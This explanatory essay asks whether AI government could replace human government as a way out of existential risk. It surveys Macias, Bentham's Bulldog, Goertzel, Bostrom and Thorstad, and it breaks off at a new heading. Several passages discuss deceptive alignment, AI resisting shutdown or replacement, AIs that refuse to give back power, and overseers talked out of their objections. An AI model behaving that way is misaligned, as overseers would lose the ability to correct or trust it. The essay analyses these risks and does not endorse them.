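# Can AI government replace flawed human government as a way out of existential risk?

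## What AI government means, and what it is supposed to end

AI government is rule in which artificial intelligence systems make, or help make, the decisions that now belong to elected politicians and appointed officials. Its advocates give several reasons for it, including corruption and slow bureaucracy, but the most serious is human survival. They argue that humanity has nuclear weapons and may soon have something worse, and that human institutions make mistakes too often to keep such things safely for centuries. They conclude that machines with better judgment should make some or all of these decisions. Both "existential risk" and "AI government" need defining, because writers use each term for quite different things.

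### Existential risk and how it accumulates

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Permanence matters more in this definition than the number of dead. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a close variant in *The Precipice* (2020). The post *What is existential security* quotes him on risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and notes that an unrecoverable dystopia could qualify, as well as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A bad machine government that nobody could ever remove would therefore itself be an existential catastrophe,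 so anyone who proposes AI government has to count both the risk it adds and the risk it removes.

The annual hazard is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. If it stays at a constant value h, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/h years. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). This is his considered judgement rather than a measured frequency, but it illustrates the arithmetic. Spread evenly over the century, it gives an annual hazard of about 0.18 per cent, or one in 550. Hardly anyone would notice such a hazard from one year to the next, but if it lasted a thousand years, humanity would have only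 about a 16 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe.

Ord calls the present era the Precipice and, as AlterNet reports, dates it from the first atomic explosion. Others use the term "acute risk period". *Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines it as the time in which destroying all of civilisation is possible. On this definition, the period ends once humanity has matured and spread so far that no single act could destroy everyone. For an argument about institutions, it is more useful to define an acute risk period by the rate of risk, as a span of history in which existential risk per year is unusually high and might later fall for good.

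Whether existential risk will eventually fall is in dispute. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes the hopeful view, called the time of perils hypothesis, as fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk followed by a risk below 1 per cent per century. Thorstad examined three arguments for the hypothesis and found none of them convincing. One is that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that risk will drop when wisdom catches up. The case for AI government is in effect a version of this argument in which the wisdom comes from machines. A temporary AI government could be enough if the dangerous period will end on its own, but otherwise the government would have to keep the risk down permanently.

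Existential security is a lasting state in which existential risk per year is low enough for humanity to survive for a very long time. Ord describes it as a place where risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security* reproduces his figures, which show how demanding "stays low" is. A risk of 1 per cent per century would be a huge improvement on one in six, but if it held constant, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the last (1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on), the total would never exceed 10 per cent, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be roughly 90.5 per cent. A constant risk would also do if it were small enough, according to the post. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion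 years.

So a government that got the world through one bad century would not have achieved existential security. Ord expects security to require major changes to norms and institutions so that humanity becomes more prudent and patient. Advocates of AI government think these changes must include who, or what, makes the decisions.

### Three levels of delegation

In AI-assisted government, humans hold the power to decide, and AI supplies forecasts, options, drafts or mediation. Under bounded AI authority, an AI system makes binding decisions in a defined field, with a mandate that humans can suspend or revoke. Handoff is the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems.

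Suppose hospitals in two distant cities report an unknown pneumonia on the same evening, and a laboratory finds that parts of the pathogen's genome look engineered. Closing the borders at once might contain the outbreak, but it would also strand travellers, interrupt medical supplies and cost a lot of money, possibly for a false alarm.

Under AI-assisted government, the cabinet meets that night and considers an AI system's estimate of, say, a 30 per cent chance that somebody made the pathogen, its projection of infections for each day of delay, and its draft order to close the borders. The ministers decide whether to issue the order, and they may distrust the estimate and wait until morning. Parliament or a court can overturn their decision. Because the ministers made the decision, they, rather than the AI system, are responsible for the result and may lose office over it.

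Bounded AI authority requires a law passed beforehand. For example, a law could allow the system to close the borders for up to fourteen days whenever its estimate crosses a stated threshold. The system could then close them overnight, before ministers had met. The cabinet could lift the order the next morning, and parliament could withdraw the mandate. It is less clear who would be accountable for the result. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a paper on giving advanced AI limited public authority, uses a standard division of accountability into transparency (open reasons), answerability (a duty to justify decisions before some forum) and sanctionability (consequences for poor performance). An AI system might satisfy the first two. But it has no office or reputation to lose in the way a minister has, so the consequences must fall on the legislators who wrote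 the mandate, or on the agency and the supplier that run the system.

Democracies already delegate decisions to unelected bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts, and Rost takes these as the baseline. Such delegation works because the legislature can watch the body, assess its performance and take the power back. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, their roles could reverse, because the system would understand them much better than they understood it. The cabinet in the example could still lift the closure order, but it might have no way of telling whether it should.

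After a handoff, the AI system decides whether to close the borders and for how long, what to ration, and how to deal with the foreign state where the pathogen seems to have started. It may consult people, and a parliament might keep the formal right to overrule it, but parliament would have to use that right against the system on which the rest of the state depends. Nobody is fully accountable for the result, because the system can explain itself but nobody can impose consequences on it. The people who agreed to the handoff are accountable only for that choice. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) points out that the party handing off could be a single AI company, a government, a coalition of governments or humanity as a whole, and that the AI systems might later hand decisions back, which is a reason to preserve human institutions in the meantime. But under a mandate humans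 can revoke the AI's power themselves, whereas after a handoff they may get it back only if the AI systems choose to return it.

Formal rules do not determine which of these levels a country is at. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of handoff to AIs*, says that people have handed off decisions when a human is technically "in the loop" but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. Kokotajlo gives an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a human Oversight Committee has the right to command a group of superintelligent systems. The systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object, because the systems have patiently explained why each of its earlier objections was mistaken. A commenter on the post describes a milder case, in which a president makes every decision himself but bases his decisions on briefings written by an AI. By this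 standard, the cabinet in the pathogen example governs only if it can reject the forecast and sometimes does so for good reasons.

Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust, by which he means letting AI systems into a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to. A state can hand over few decisions but a lot of trust. For example, if a system decides only on border closures but has deep access to police and airport networks, the state is trusting it with far more than borders.

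### Neighbouring ideas

AI regulation is the reverse of AI government, because humans make the rules for AI systems and license, test or ban them. People often confuse the two because "AI governance" usually means regulation.

Automating routine administration is different from AI government. When a tax office uses software to calculate what each household owes, parliament has already made the political decision in the tax law, and the software applies it to each case. Many governments use such systems, some with bad results, but the systems do not make political decisions such as whether to open or close a border.

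A handoff of government to AI is meant to be voluntary, unlike the classic fear of AI safety research, in which an AI seizes power that nobody gave it. This distinction weakens if the AI later refuses to give up power, since a ruler who takes office lawfully and then refuses to leave is in much the same position as a usurper. There is also a middle case in which nobody decides to hand over power. Ministries and companies could pass one task after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until the systems made most of the important decisions without anyone having voted for it.

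### Alignment and corrigibility

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's actual aims match those it is meant to have. The two can differ because developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and whatever aims it has emerge from that process rather than being written in directly. A system that learned to keep the count of reported infections low might do so by controlling an outbreak or by cutting back on testing. Good behaviour in trials is incomplete evidence of alignment, because a system with different aims could behave well while it judged that someone was testing it. Researchers whose work Rost reviews call this deceptive alignment. An AI government poses a further problem, because people disagree about which aims it is meant to have.

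Corrigibility is an AI system's acceptance of correction, replacement and shutdown. Rost follows the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues, who describe a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with such interventions despite having incentives to resist them. A system that aims to stop an epidemic and expects its replacement to reopen the borders has a reason to prevent the replacement, even without malice or fear of death. Rost likens corrigibility to a constitutional limit on a human office-holder, except that it has to hold technically as well as legally. Whether anyone can build it into a system capable enough to resist is still an open research question. Bounded AI authority depends on the answer, because a mandate is revocable only if the system that holds it will accept losing it.

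### From Asimov to the essays of the 2020s

The idea that machines might rule to keep the peace dates back at least to Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which machines run the world economy and make conflict avoidable, or "evitable". *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a case for handoff by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, opens with an exchange from the story. One speaker finds the prospect horrible, and the other answers that it may be wonderful, since only the Machines are now inevitable.

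In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a massive number of robots. It would hold off the Singularity until humanity had worked out what kind of Singularity it wanted. The Singularity is a point at which technology, and AI above all, advances so fast that nobody can foresee the outcome. The system would help to abolish disease and scarcity, and it would block technologies that threatened its mission. It would be strongly inhibited from rewriting its preprogrammed goals, and from acting in ways that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance. It would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

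Goertzel rests the proposal on five premises. The first is that nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. The second is that, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and money. The third is that humanity's ability to monitor them falls behind. The fourth is that a nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable, which is why the nanny's term of office is limited.

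The fourth premise is the weakest. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's reply that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a more ambitious AI safe. If they are right, building a nanny first would save little work. Goertzel argues that an AI built to pursue certain goals would have no reason to turn greedy or tyrannical, because the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general. He may well be right, but this addresses only the worry that the nanny would abandon its goals. He concedes that there is no perfect solution to the worry that its makers would state those goals imprecisely. As a safeguard, he proposes a further goal of staying open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that the nanny has misread its other goals, but he admits that it might misread this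 one too.

The nanny is a handoff, although its limited term makes it resemble bounded AI authority. Humans can make suggestions to it but cannot dismiss it, and after 200 years it passes control to a more intelligent AI, with no requirement that power return to people. It could also be installed without humanity's agreement. Goertzel accepts that installing it would take either unprecedented cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting "without asking everybody else's permission". His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny designed to hold the Singularity off forever.

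When writers took up the idea in essays of the 2020s, AI systems were already drafting laws and arguing about policy with users. Some of these writers start from nuclear weapons and propose that a general AI replace human political systems to end the acute risk period. Others, such as Bentham's Bulldog, start from the quality of the decisions that wise machines could make. These writers have a lasting transfer of power in mind, unlike Goertzel, who wanted a guardian with a term of office.

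## The argument that AI government is the way out of existential risk

Arturo Macias (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, argues that humanity should develop advanced AI quickly to replace human governments before they stumble into a nuclear war. He posted the essay that April on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, and several readers disputed it in the comments. Three years later, Bentham's Bulldog also argued for machine rule, sharing most of Macias's premises but starting from moral philosophy and wanting to wait much longer.

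### Macias's argument from nuclear weapons

Macias argues that a financial crash, an ecological disaster or a quarrel between states would not end civilisation by itself, but each makes war more likely, and a war between nuclear powers can turn into a nuclear exchange. He calls nuclear war a funnel through which lesser crises become existential ones. If he is right, making the world safe requires governments to guard their warheads and also to handle every serious crisis well enough to avoid war, for as long as the weapons exist. If the risk never falls, an accident will happen sooner or later.

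He sees two ways out of existential risk. One is slow social progress, which he calls organic stabilisation. Conquest gains a country less when wealth comes from education and technology rather than land. Richer societies are less violent, and trade and personal ties between the elites of different countries give each side something to lose. The other way out is a technological deus ex machina.

For about twenty-five years, social progress seemed to be enough of a way out of existential risk. Macias, who was six during the nuclear scares of 1983, saw the Cold War end, national economies become more connected, and the great powers move from rule by single leaders to rule by groups. After the mid-2010s, much of this progress reversed. Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with his own power, Vladimir Putin took Russia to war in Ukraine, and North Korea built a nuclear arsenal.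 Macias concludes that "human institutions have an error margin clearly above what is tolerable" for the nuclear age. He worries most about autocracies, because their elites never form the cross-border ties that hold open societies back from war.

This history shows that countries can undo decades of political progress in a few years, so nobody should count on progress alone. It does not support Macias's stronger conclusion that the hazard of nuclear war can never fall for good. He partly concedes this when he says that the slow exit is "not totally impracticable" and that social science may yet produce methods of government safe enough for a nuclear world.

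Macias puts more hope in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He says a superhuman version would find political solutions that no human mind could develop and predict events far better than people can. Because it would not be human, it would have no "particularistic incentives", meaning no party, class or nation of its own to favour. He infers that it would enjoy immense political legitimacy, and that countries following its lead would gain a decisive advantage over the rest. He knows that people fear a conflict of interests between AI and humanity, but he thinks the conflict among human groups is the most intractable alignment problem. He doesn't say how anyone would install such a government. When he writes that AGI can "replace" political systems, he seems to mean that it would take over the power to decide,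 but countries could also follow its lead while their own ministers kept that power.

Macias concludes that "accelerationism is the only prudent strategy". Accelerationism is the view that people should speed technology up rather than slow it down. In the essay's last line, he urges humanity to "recklessly gamble for resurrection". Economists use that phrase for a nearly bankrupt firm that makes wild bets because its owners have little left to lose. Such a bet is sensible only for someone close to ruin, so the argument depends on how close to ruin humanity is. He gives no figure for this, only his opinion that nuclear war is among the most likely causes of death for a person of his age, then about 45, in the northern hemisphere.

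### The replies in the comments

The simplest objection, made by a commenter called TGGP beneath Macias's essay, is that nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe. Another reader, commenting on the Progress Forum's copy of the essay, complains that Macias cites no evidence that present arsenals could kill everyone, and says that under even pessimistic scientific estimates, about 40 per cent of people would survive.

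Macias accepts that even a full nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would leave survivors, but he expects them to live in military aristocracies, totalitarian states and stretches of anarchy. Any state that survived would have nuclear supremacy as its only goal. He argues that if civilisation needed 1,000 years to recover from a nuclear war and a major one happened every 150 years, it would never recover. He adds that if one of these states eventually built AGI, it would build it for war.

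This answer fits the definition of existential risk, since the loss would be permanent. But it depends on a forecast about the survivors for which Macias gives no evidence. Jackson Wagner, who wrote the longest reply to Macias, agrees that a nuclear war would make civilisation poorer and more warlike, but thinks civilisation would still have a chance to recover. If Wagner is right, existential catastrophe through nuclear war is less likely than nuclear war itself, perhaps much less.

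Wagner also tries to quantify the danger. A person of 45 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so for nuclear war to be the largest single risk, its annual chance would have to be at least about 0.2 per cent. He finds that believable, because a group of forecasters had estimated a chance of around 0.5 per cent that the war in Ukraine would escalate to a full-scale nuclear war. But at 0.5 per cent a year, the risk of nuclear war adds up to about 15 per cent by 2053, and Wagner isn't sure that this exceeds the risk of an AI catastrophe over the same thirty years. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would also be more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone.

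Macias argues that AI is a smaller danger than nuclear war by appealing to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. He reasons that a civilisation destroyed by nuclear war would leave nothing for us to detect, whereas an AI that destroyed its makers would survive and spread across the universe. He takes the lack of any sign of such AIs to suggest that nuclear war destroys civilisations more often. Wagner replies that if such AIs expanded at a large fraction of the speed of light, nobody would see them coming. The sky would then look empty whichever danger was more common, so its emptiness is little evidence about which is greater.

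Wagner would happily accept ten more years of nuclear risk in exchange for ten more years of alignment research. He doesn't want an indefinite pause, because he thinks a nuclear war or a secret AI project would eventually end it badly. He proposes a pause of a few years while Western governments work out regulation, followed by a decade of slower, more centralised development alongside a large public programme on alignment. Macias was not persuaded, and in a later post, *World and Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, he reviews some of the standard writings on AI risk and concludes that a pause is not advisable. One reason he gives in the comments for being calm is that nobody trains current systems to preserve themselves, but a system can resist shutdown just to finish its task.

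Macias challenged his critics to name their own way out, and Wagner proposes better human institutions, such as improved voting methods and futarchy, which combines voting with prediction markets. Macias asks how anyone would export an ideal republic to Russia, China or North Korea, whose entrenched elites would fight it. Wagner thinks competition might do it, as it did when China and Russia gave up central planning to keep pace with richer rivals, though he admits that democracy's advantage over autocracy looks less overwhelming than capitalism's advantage over planning. In his scenario, countries that refused to reform would fall behind until the United States could field some technology, perhaps aligned AI or a very good missile defence, that ended the danger from their weapons. Macias replies that he agrees with all of Wagner's political positions.

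Exporting AI government poses the same problem as exporting human reforms. An autocrat who would reject a better constitution has every reason to reject a machine that would replace him. Macias expects states that follow AGI to outcompete the others, but Wagner proposes the same mechanism for human reforms. That competition could also be dangerous while it lasted, since a nuclear power that expected to fall behind permanently might prefer to fight early.

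### The case for handing off to wiser machines

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote the 2026 essay as a personal guest post for Forethought, a research organisation, while a visiting scholar there. The blogger argues that AIs could make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Nuclear war plays almost no part in the essay.

The argument from virtue is that evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers build AIs to follow moral directives, so there is less of a limit on how honest or compassionate an AI could be. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that current models are already nicer and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. The evidence for this view is that models give reasonable answers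 to high-stakes questions. But giving a good answer is much easier than behaving well in office, where an AI would have real power and face rivals trying to deceive it.

Intelligence matters because superintelligence will create hard problems. Someone will have to divide the resources of space without wasteful competition, and stop small groups from using future technology to threaten whole civilisations. Some of these decisions may also be needed faster than any human can make them. This part of the case is the closest to Macias because it relies on the claim that technology will outrun human institutions, although most of the dangers do not exist yet.

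The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand control to AIs that think carefully about moral philosophy and sometimes change their values as a result. Nearly every past society did terrible things that seemed normal at the time, such as torturing criminals and launching needless wars, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. An AI that preserved today's values would therefore preserve today's mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the right values, and that an unguided world, which human control would probably produce, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If both guesses are right, human control would probably forfeit more than 99 per cent of the future's potential value, even without a war. Losing that much permanently would count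 as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, so the essay is an argument about existential risk, though it depends heavily on the two guesses.

Bentham's Bulldog wants people to check six things before they hand most critical decisions to AIs. The first is alignment, which requires strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden schemes. That evidence could come from consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Second, the AIs should have philosophical aptitude, which professional philosophers could help to judge. Third, they should want to keep revising their values rather than lock them in permanently. Fourth, they need coherence, meaning stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current models lack. Fifth, they need to be intelligent enough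 for the decisions they make, and vastly superior to humans before they make most of them. Sixth, people should have tested them on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. Whether an AI could run a company could be judged fairly well from the company's results. Scheming is harder to rule out, because good behaviour in trials is weak evidence, so testers would have to rely heavily on interpretability. Philosophical aptitude may be harder still to certify, since philosophers don't agree on the answers. And a company can go bankrupt without catastrophe for humanity, so success in running one is little evidence that an AI would make good decisions when humanity has to get them right the first time.

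Macias sets no such tests. He wants to reach AGI quickly, although he doubts that it is close, and he expects states to adopt AGI rule because it works. Bentham's Bulldog wants a gradual handoff, perhaps by giving political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber human voters. The blogger says that people shouldn't hand off until they are sure they have solved alignment, and that in 500 years humanity will either know whether it has solved it or be dead. But the blogger makes an exception, "unless the alternative is worse", and Macias believes that it is. The two therefore disagree less about principle than about how dangerous another year of human rule is.

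### The premises they share

Neither writer lists the premises, but the argument needs six of them:

1. Human government keeps existential risk high.
2. AI would judge better than human rulers do.
3. It would use its judgement for everyone's benefit.
4. Ruling better, for everyone's benefit, would entitle it to rule.
5. Humans could correct its mistakes, or would not need to.
6. Nothing milder would reduce the risk enough.

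Macias spends most of his essay on the failings of human government. He covers the AI's judgement, impartiality and right to rule in a few sentences, and says nothing about correction. Bentham's Bulldog says much more about the later premises, and replies to the worries that handoff would disenfranchise humans, that nobody could reverse it, and that a human veto would be safer.

Two steps in Macias's argument need more support. An AI without particularistic incentives would have no human faction to favour, but it might be equally indifferent to all of us rather than care about everyone. He also infers the AI's "immense political legitimacy" directly from its abilities, but legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from the skill to rule well. He may be describing only acceptance, which means that people regard a ruler as rightful, and people have accepted many rulers who had no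 right to their power.

Macias's own essay also casts doubt on the claim that no milder measure would be enough, because it lists several other technologies that could reduce the danger. Small power plants and decentralised manufacturing would leave an enemy fewer large targets, cheap rockets might make a missile shield possible, and synthetic food could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. AI could help develop all of these without governing.

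The more power an advocate wants to delegate to AI, the more of the six premises they have to defend. An advocate of AI-assisted government needs to show only that human rulers make dangerous mistakes and that AI can help them make fewer. An advocate of bounded AI authority must also show that the system would serve the public within its field and accept the loss of its mandate, though its right to decide could come from the legislature that delegated the power. An advocate of a permanent handoff must defend all six premises.

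### Transfer now or later

Even if all six premises are true, it might be a mistake to transfer power this year but right to do it in ten years, because the transfer is itself dangerous and research may make it safer. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A civilisation faces a state risk for as long as it stays in a dangerous condition, and a transition risk only while it passes from one condition to another. Nuclear war under human government is a state risk, while the chance that a new AI government turns out to have disastrous aims is mainly a transition risk.

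Let p be the chance of existential catastrophe each year under human government. Let q0 be the chance that a transfer to AI government today ends in catastrophe, and qn the chance that a transfer after n years does. Assume for now that a successful transfer removes all existential risk. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

If p is 0.5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe within 30 years is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 per cent. (Wagner's 15 per cent comes from adding the yearly figures, which slightly overstates the total.) A transfer today with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would therefore be more dangerous than 30 more years of human government. The cumulative risk under human government would take about 45 years to reach 20 per cent.

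The more useful comparison is with a later transfer. A transfer today succeeds with probability 1 − q0. A transfer after n years succeeds only if humanity first survives the wait, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and then survives the transfer, which has probability 1 − qn. So transferring now is better only if

1 − q0 > (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − qn).

Suppose that q0, the risk that a transfer today fails, is 20 per cent, and that ten years of research would reduce it to 5 per cent. If p, the annual risk of catastrophe while waiting, is 0.5 per cent, the chance of success after waiting is 0.951 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a transfer today. Waiting gives the better odds unless p exceeds about 1.7 per cent. If that rate persisted, the chance of catastrophe within a century would be about 82 per cent, whereas Ord's estimate for the coming century, from all causes, is one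 in six. On these numbers, someone who wants to transfer power at once has to be far more pessimistic than Ord.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, as these illustrative cases show:

| Risk of transfer today | Risk of transfer after waiting | Length of wait | Annual hazard above which transferring now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10 years | 1.7% |
| 20% | 5% | 30 years | 0.6% |
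| 50% | 10% | 10 years | 5.7% |
| 20% | 18% | 10 years | 0.25% |

The last row supports Macias. If ten years of waiting reduced the danger of a transfer only from 20 to 18 per cent, a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year would be enough to make an immediate transfer better, with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe against 78 per cent. The case for waiting therefore depends on using the time well, which is why Wagner combines the pause with a research programme. However, p should count only the nuclear wars from which civilisation would never recover, which weakens the case for an immediate transfer. If one in ten nuclear wars were unrecoverable, a 0.5 per cent annual hazard of nuclear war would mean a 0.05 per cent annual hazard of existential catastrophe, or about 1.5 per cent over thirty years.

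*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits a 2021 model by Binder with a rule for when to stop waiting and launch a superintelligence. Under this rule, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than that year's background hazard. For example, if the risk of a transfer starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth of its value each year, and p is 0.5 per cent, the best wait is 14 years, by which time the risk of the transfer has fallen below 5 per cent. If p never fell, waiting for ever would be the worst choice, because catastrophe would eventually be certain. But Wagner's better institutions or Macias's organic stabilisation might lower p.

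Bostrom himself comes closer to Macias's haste, but he addresses a different problem, which is that everyone now alive will die within decades unless somebody cures ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. When he allows for safety progress, the best delay is still usually no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon lowers the risk and slow progress means that waiting lowers it little. For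 many settings of the model, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The 97 per cent figure is not a guide to acceptable existential risk because it counts only the interests of people alive today. Humanity would survive their deaths from old age, as it has survived the deaths of every earlier generation. Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work. If the goal is humanity's survival, a 97 per cent risk would be worth taking only if extinction were otherwise almost certain. A superintelligence could also cure diseases without governing anyone, so even a sound argument for launching one would not justify letting it rule. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

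### Whether the danger would end

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a successful transfer removes all existential risk. Suppose instead that an annual hazard s remains afterwards. If we compare the chances of surviving to the same distant date, transferring now is better only if

1 − q0 > ((1 − p) / (1 − s))ⁿ × (1 − qn).

The argument now depends on how far the transfer lowers the hazard. In the first example, with s at 0.3 per cent, the threshold for p rises from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent. If s equals p, the transfer does not lower the hazard at all and adds a danger of its own. Some hazard would very probably remain. If one nuclear power handed its government to an AI and the others did not, that country would still face their missiles. New technologies would also keep appearing under any government.

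Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils hypothesis are more general. In *High risk, low reward* he first shows how much depends on it. He assumes a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe per century and calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If the danger drops only to 1 per cent, the cut is worth 1.6. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century at every later level of risk he considers. He compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, whereas the second will almost certainly die whatever they do. The advocates of AI government who are most pessimistic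 about current risk therefore have the most to prove, because they need it to arrive soon and then keep risk very low for a very long time.

Pessimists usually say that risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful still, which suggests that risk will rise. Expecting risk to fall means believing that humanity will soon learn to manage its inventions, and he doubts that growing wisdom would be enough. If all countries united into one actor, it would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China, which hold more than 15 per cent each. For any country with at least 5 per cent, uniting would therefore increase the reason to care about existential risk at most twentyfold, far less than the pessimist needs.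 More patient institutions would help too, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. An AI government appeals partly because it need not depend on voters, but it would have to override them to be that patient.

Growing wealth may be another way out of existential risk. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about survival, so they spend more on safety, and existential risk first rises and then falls. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered diseases, which come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, although each country would rather let others pay for global safety. And safety technology can be dangerous,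 since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. AI government has the same problem, because a system strong enough to stop every state from using nuclear weapons would be strong enough to do comparable harm.

*Time of perils*, a wiki entry from the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the more hopeful view of the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will make humanity immune to natural disasters. But natural disasters are a small part of the total risk. Thorstad notes that Ord puts the existential risk from them at one in 10,000 for the next century. For the same reason, Thorstad doubts that settling other planets would help soon enough. It would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that controlled all life on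 Earth would be unlikely to fail against a few colonists on Mars.

In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He sets this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper, so his doubts do not refute AI government. They may even help its advocates, because if wisdom, wealth and space settlement cannot bring risk down, people who still hope for existential security have fewer options left.

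*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that a benign superintelligent "singleton", a single decision-maker with no rivals, might permanently neutralise the other existential risks. The post gives a probability of 5 or 10 per cent that this or some other development will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the reply was that it was a subjective judgement. A chance of that size may be enough to justify caring about the distant future, which is what the post sets out to defend, but it is a weak basis for handing government over to an AI.

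The post also argues that assuming a constant yearly risk of extinction can mislead when nobody knows how large that risk is. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1 per cent per year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that this figure was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally credible should put the chance of surviving that long at about 18 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the lower figure is right. Humanity might then have a long future even if the risk never falls sharply and AI never governs.

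Thorstad and *Extinction risk and longtermism* agree that suppressing risk temporarily is not enough. This is a problem for the more cautious forms of AI government, because the old hazard could return if a parliament revoked the AI's mandate or if Goertzel's AI nanny gave up control after 200 years. A singleton that nobody could remove might keep risk down permanently, but any serious flaw in its aims would also be permanent. Making the transfer permanent therefore raises q0, the danger of the transfer itself.

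## Which failures of human government cause existential risk

Governments endanger humanity by making mistakes, but also by failing to act on dangers they understand well, either because they have no incentive to act or because acting alone would leave them worse off. Macias accounts only for the mistakes when he says that human institutions have too large an error margin. Better judgement would cure only some of the four failures that matter most here, which are mistaken beliefs, short time horizons, reckless or malevolent leaders, and conflict between states that each act rationally.

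### Mistaken beliefs

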